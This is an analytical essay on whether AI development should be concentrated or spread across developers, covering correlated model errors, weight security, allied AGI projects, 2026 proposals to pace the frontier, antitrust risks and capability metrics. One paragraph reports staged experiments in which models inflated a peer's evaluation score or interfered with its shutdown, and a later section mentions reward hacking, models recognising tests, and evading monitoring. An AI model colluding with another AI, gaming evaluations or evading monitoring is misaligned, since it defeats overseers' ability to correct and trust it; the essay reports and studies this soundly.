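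*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But this is also true of human forecasters, so it doesn't explain the difference.

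*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts two models as failing together only if they choose the same wrong answer. It reports that an estimate of how differently two models produce their answers predicts how often this happens.

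These studies concern wrong answers on tests and forecasts. Nobody has measured whether misaligned behaviour is as strongly correlated between developers' models. The correlation might be weaker, because each developer does its own training on how a model should behave. If it were also 0.77, the chance that four systems were all misaligned would be 15%, only slightly below the 20% for one system.

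Checking also fails if the systems cooperate against the people relying on them. In 2026 experiments, researchers asked models to evaluate another model that would be shut down after a poor result. Some inflated its score or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. The researchers had staged these situations, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

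Policies that keep developers at comparable levels can therefore weaken one of the main benefits of having several. Distillation is the clearest case, because the follower learns directly from the leader's answers, including its mistakes. Plan A proposes publishing all methods, which would lead developers to adopt the same techniques and any flaws in them, a risk of openness that Bostrom warned about in 2016. Giving a follower more compute copies nothing from the leader, so it is the best way to create parity if the aim is for the systems to check one another.

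### Several targets for thieves

Several commenters thought one project would be much easier to secure, because a thief needs only the least protected copy of a frontier model. In one commenter's example, which used invented numbers, a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project and a 33% chance with each of three smaller ones. Its chance of succeeding at least once against the three is then 70%. The three would be as safe together as the single project only if the chance of theft from each were about 21%.

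Hadshar answered that the comparison with one project matters less than whether each project is secure enough. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5, of a five-level security scale devised by RAND researchers. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the top two levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had reached level 3 at the time. He wrote that the higher levels would involve intrusive vetting, cramped rooms without windows, a ban on personal devices and limits on foreign travel. A company that adopted these measures alone would lose staff to its rivals, so he expected companies to adopt them only if the government required all of them to do so.

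Another commenter objected that Hadshar and Davidson had compared one project with several at the same date instead of at the same level of AI. The commenter argued that a thief has as much reason to steal a model of a given capability from one project as from several, and that one project would guard it better. Hadshar replied that Beijing would infer from a merger that Washington considered AGI decisive, and would try harder to steal it.

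### Sharing capabilities to prevent a coup

Davidson and Hadshar returned to the danger of coups in a 2025 Forethought report written with Lukas Finnveden, *AI-Enabled Coups*. AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs today. The report recommends that developers give several independent bodies access to their strongest capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access. It also recommends that developers train models not to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and tell outsiders what the models can do. The report advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

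The recipients needn't be AI developers. A legislature or a court with an AI as capable as the executive's could examine what the executive was doing, without having trained a model itself. This is a narrower kind of parity than parity between developers, and it adds no competitor to the race. However, the supplier might withdraw the model during a coup, so the recipient has to have more than one supplier or run the model on computers it controls.

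*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that having several projects could remove much of the concern about a single dominant one. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise between one project and several. A central project would do only pretraining and safety tests, and would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The companies would start on equal terms, but all their products would come from the same model and could have the same hidden flaw.

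### The case for one allied project

Two proposals would replace the competing developers with one project that several democracies run together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while. It could then slow down at the critical stage, when even a pause of a few months might be very valuable, and ban particularly dangerous uses. He wants several countries to own the project so that none controls superintelligence alone.

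Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage, whoever controlled its AI would in effect govern the world, so it matters who owns the project. A private company is the least likely to gain that advantage, because its government could take it over first. A group of democracies is safer than one government, on this view, because the others can object if one member becomes authoritarian.

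Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help pay for. That programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, eight allied founders and any country that buys in, including China | The United States, democratic allies and companies |
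| Who decides | The United States has 52% of the votes, and major decisions need two thirds | Mainly the US government, after consulting the others |
| Computers | Half in the United States and half in other founding countries, with switches that every founder can use to disable them | Probably all in the United States |
| Weights | Encrypted, with a part held by each founder | At one secure site, perhaps with copies for licensed bodies in member countries |
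| Other developers | Need permission for training above 10^27 operations | Join over time, and may lose access to the best chips |

MacAskill's voting rules would give the United States 52% of the vote, enough to settle ordinary questions alone and to block any proposal. Major decisions, including what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States and the other founders, who would together hold 15%, would have just over two thirds of the vote. The allies could therefore block an American plan for the AI's values but could not impose their own.

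The split weights and shared switches are MacAskill's answer to Hadshar and Davidson's question of what would stop a central project from ignoring its rules. They are physical, so they are harder to cancel than a policy. They would work best early on, because the project has to assemble the weights to run the model, and a member that secretly copied them then would no longer need the others. MacAskill admits that the US government might not accept allies controlling the switches, and offers a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

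In the allied project Belfield describes, the allies would have no formal vote, but they could complain or leave. A threat to leave would be serious coming from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, because the project would need their chips and chip-making machines, though less serious once it had the chips. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. He presents the ranking as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

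Both plans rely on compute to keep rivals out, and recent progress makes this harder. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of the compute that MacAskill's limit allows, so a company could build something close to today's frontier without permission. His draft treaty allows members to change the limit. Belfield assumed that more capable models would keep needing much more compute, and wrote that his plans would be much less compelling if better methods changed that.

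MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If that happens, a monopoly would have fewer benefits to weigh against the power it concentrates.

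## Agreements to slow down and the developers behind the leaders

A single project could slow down whenever its owners chose, but separate companies can slow down together only by agreement. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading companies began to call for such an agreement. Smaller developers objected that a slowdown would keep them behind for good. Whether they are right depends on which work would have to stop.

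### From a letter to proposed laws

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, four days after the industry letter defending open weights. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The first 1,134 signers all worked for leading AI companies. They included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

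The letter asked for the means to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it didn't call for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

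Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

They did not all want the same thing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that regulators could also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels if safeguards had not improved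 to match.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a movable cap on how far AI may surpass human ability. A company would have to show that it could control the risks of the next level before moving up. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that the two didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, wants the United States to negotiate a freeze with China. Both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that leading AI systems would not escape human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. President Trump opposes a slowdown and wrote that only China was happy about the idea. He has also called the prospect of AI taking over the world a "HOAX," according to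 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### What a limit does to a follower

Take a follower six months behind the leader, with both improving at 14 points a year on Epoch's index. The gap is 7 points.

If governments set a ceiling at the leader's current level and did not restrict developers below it, the follower would halve the gap in three months and catch up in six.

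If all training stops, the gap is still 7 points after a year, and the follower is still six months behind when training resumes. The leader keeps selling the best model and could serve more customers with the chips it had used for research. OpenAI, which spends about half of its compute budget on research, could roughly double the compute it uses to answer queries.

A rule that only slows the leader falls in between. If the leader moves at half speed and the follower at full speed, a six-month gap closes in a year. Amodei's extra year could work this way. If the leader would have reached a critical level in one year and pacing stretches this to two, an unrestricted follower six months behind catches up after the first year.

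| Proposal | What would stop | A follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's freeze | Training and release of new models in both countries | Stays behind |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training or use above a set level without matching safeguards | Catches up while the leaders are stuck at the threshold |
| Amodei's waiting period | Research use of a much stronger new model for 60 to 90 days | Gains some ground |
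| OpenAI's cap | Moving up a level without showing control of its risks | Catches up while the leaders are stuck at the cap |
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Superintelligent AI, permanently | Catches up eventually |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes critics who think Amodei's plan is too weak. AI 2040's Plan A also uses a ceiling, but the governments in the plan keep raising it.

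With the waiting period, a small lead would still widen, but less abruptly. In the simple formula for AI that speeds up its own research, capability becomes infinite at a fixed date if there is no wait. If a company must wait two or three months before using each new model, growth depends on the capability it had that much earlier, so capability stays finite at every date.

Followers might not catch up under a ceiling as predicted, because the thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose would let a company continue once its safeguards were good enough, and the leaders can probably meet that condition first. Anthropic calculated that safety work took 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If every developer needed that same absolute amount of compute to pass a threshold, one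 with a tenth of Anthropic's research compute would have to use 60% of its own.

The follower's speed also depends on the leader. ChinaTalk calls this *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Its forms include distillation and waiting a few months to buy the same training tasks at a fraction of the price. The article estimates that without drafting, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of about seven. Under a ceiling, they could go on copying the models already on sale, which would probably get them most of the way to it. But the article adds about two months to the American lead for models that companies keep in-house. If governments set the ceiling at the best of those, the average Chinese developer would take about nine months to reach it at its present speed, with no public model to copy for the last part.

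Delaying releases, unlike slowing training, can widen the gap between leaders and followers. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months for safety tests but kept developing new ones, followers would have six months' less material to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to persist and perhaps widen.

Anthropic recently postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. The postponement gives followers some time, since six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month gap, but holding back models gives them less to learn from. Amodei admits that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't check how long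 the pause is.

### Catching up abroad

Trump's objection about China applies most strongly to a ceiling that binds only American companies. Such a ceiling would help Cohere, a Canadian start-up, catch up with Anthropic, but it would also help DeepSeek. Amodei therefore combines his limits with tighter export controls and measures against distillation. Together, these would narrow the gap among American companies and preserve the gap with China. He wants a global agreement to be either perfectly verifiable or so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival.

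ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so an American company that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. Slowing down would also leave China less to copy.

Under Rice's freeze, China would agree to stay about seven months behind for as long as it lasted, much as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922. A freeze with a shared ceiling would let China catch up, which would make the deal more attractive to Beijing but harder to win support for in Washington.

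### The complaints of smaller companies

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said a blanket slowdown agreed privately between companies would lock in the advantage of those with the most compute, money and customers. The AI search company Perplexity advised being sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its position.

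Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said that when large companies lock up a market, smaller competitors can no longer win customers with better products. He said they must then sell themselves to a large company or close.

Bellamy and Frosst are right about a full stop, but neither Amodei nor OpenAI has proposed one. A ceiling that held the leaders in place would help a company six months behind. The difficulty is that Amodei wants his rules to cover companies at or near the frontier and would leave a regulator to decide where "near" ends. If the line fell seven months behind the leaders, Bellamy's institute would face the same tests as Anthropic with far fewer people to pass them. With a line five months behind, the institute could keep advancing freely until it crossed the line.

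According to Lawfare, Amodei has often said that rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. That protects start-ups with modest ambitions, but it does little for one that wants to overtake Anthropic.

Critics also doubt the leaders' motives. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an essay on the two July letters, Scott (2026) argues that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. UA.News reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, says each better model costs much more than the last, so investors could see profits more clearly if the race slowed.

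The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the AI debate is public and most people are wary of the industry. He says business has less power over an issue as it becomes more politically important. This is a good reply about the law itself, but it is less reassuring about the exact line between frontier companies and the rest, which officials would draw later and revise often, with much less public attention.

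Smaller companies could also disappear without any slowdown. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a financial bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

### Why rivals need legal cover

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The complaint relies mainly on the four leaders' statements of 12 September, but also cites the July letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

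The plaintiffs' complaint is about a private agreement between competitors. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

American antitrust law has banned agreements that unreasonably restrain trade since 1890, and courts are especially strict with rivals who agree to produce less. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Plaintiffs would have more trouble proving that an agreement exists. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and would also admit outside evaluators, but publicly endorsing an idea is not the same as promising a rival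 to develop more slowly.

The four companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September. In early December, UA.News still treated the legality of a joint slowdown as uncertain and reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress about it.

Agreements to share advances can also run into antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers over a pact from the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. It charged that they had used the pact to avoid competing to develop and install the devices, since no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better one. The companies settled. A private pact among AI developers to publish every method would also remove the advantage of inventing a better one, which is part of why its supporters favor it. A pact to hold equal amounts of compute would look even more like an agreement to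 limit production.

A law that requires sharing or sets a cap avoids the antitrust problem, because companies are then obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other. Amodei asked for something smaller, a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Informal approval from officials may not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that such approval did not excuse oil companies that had worked together to raise prices, and private customers can sue even when the government chooses not to. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence that give companies a defence in antitrust cases, but the current president doesn't want a slowdown.

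Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as letting in evaluators. Pachocki's plan is legally riskier. As Kaplan recounts, he proposed that each laboratory individually adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross each one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. If the companies negotiated those limits among themselves, they would be making the kind of agreement the plaintiffs allege.

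### Measuring the level

Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its figures in November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

A limit on loss has serious flaws. IT之家 reports that Kaplan found almost the same loss for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, although their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index rose from 130 to 140. At the recent rate, a ten-point gain takes more than eight months. Most of the gain came after pretraining, where followers also benefit from distillation, so a limit on loss might hardly affect a follower that copies leaders' models this way.

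Companies also measure loss on different texts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights. A regulator therefore couldn't use the published figures to tell whether a follower had reached the leader's level. It could require every company to measure loss on the same text, but developers might then train for that text.

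Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to pursue high scores instead of doing the task as intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining behaved somewhat better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may not be real.

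He would combine several measures, including benchmark scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Benchmark scores suit a ceiling best because they put leaders and followers on one scale, but they are imprecise. An error of three points on Epoch's index equals about two and a half months of progress, so one of two equally capable developers could score above the ceiling and the other below it. A model also can't be scored until it has been trained, so a rule that blocked training in advance would have to rely on a forecast.

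Anthropic has begun to measure directly how much of its AI research and development is automated, and reported in September that Claude led 26% of it and took some part in over 90%. A limit on the share led by AI would restrict the companies most likely to pull ahead but not followers that automate less. However, Anthropic compiles the figure itself, and a regulator would need people inside each company to check which work an AI had led.
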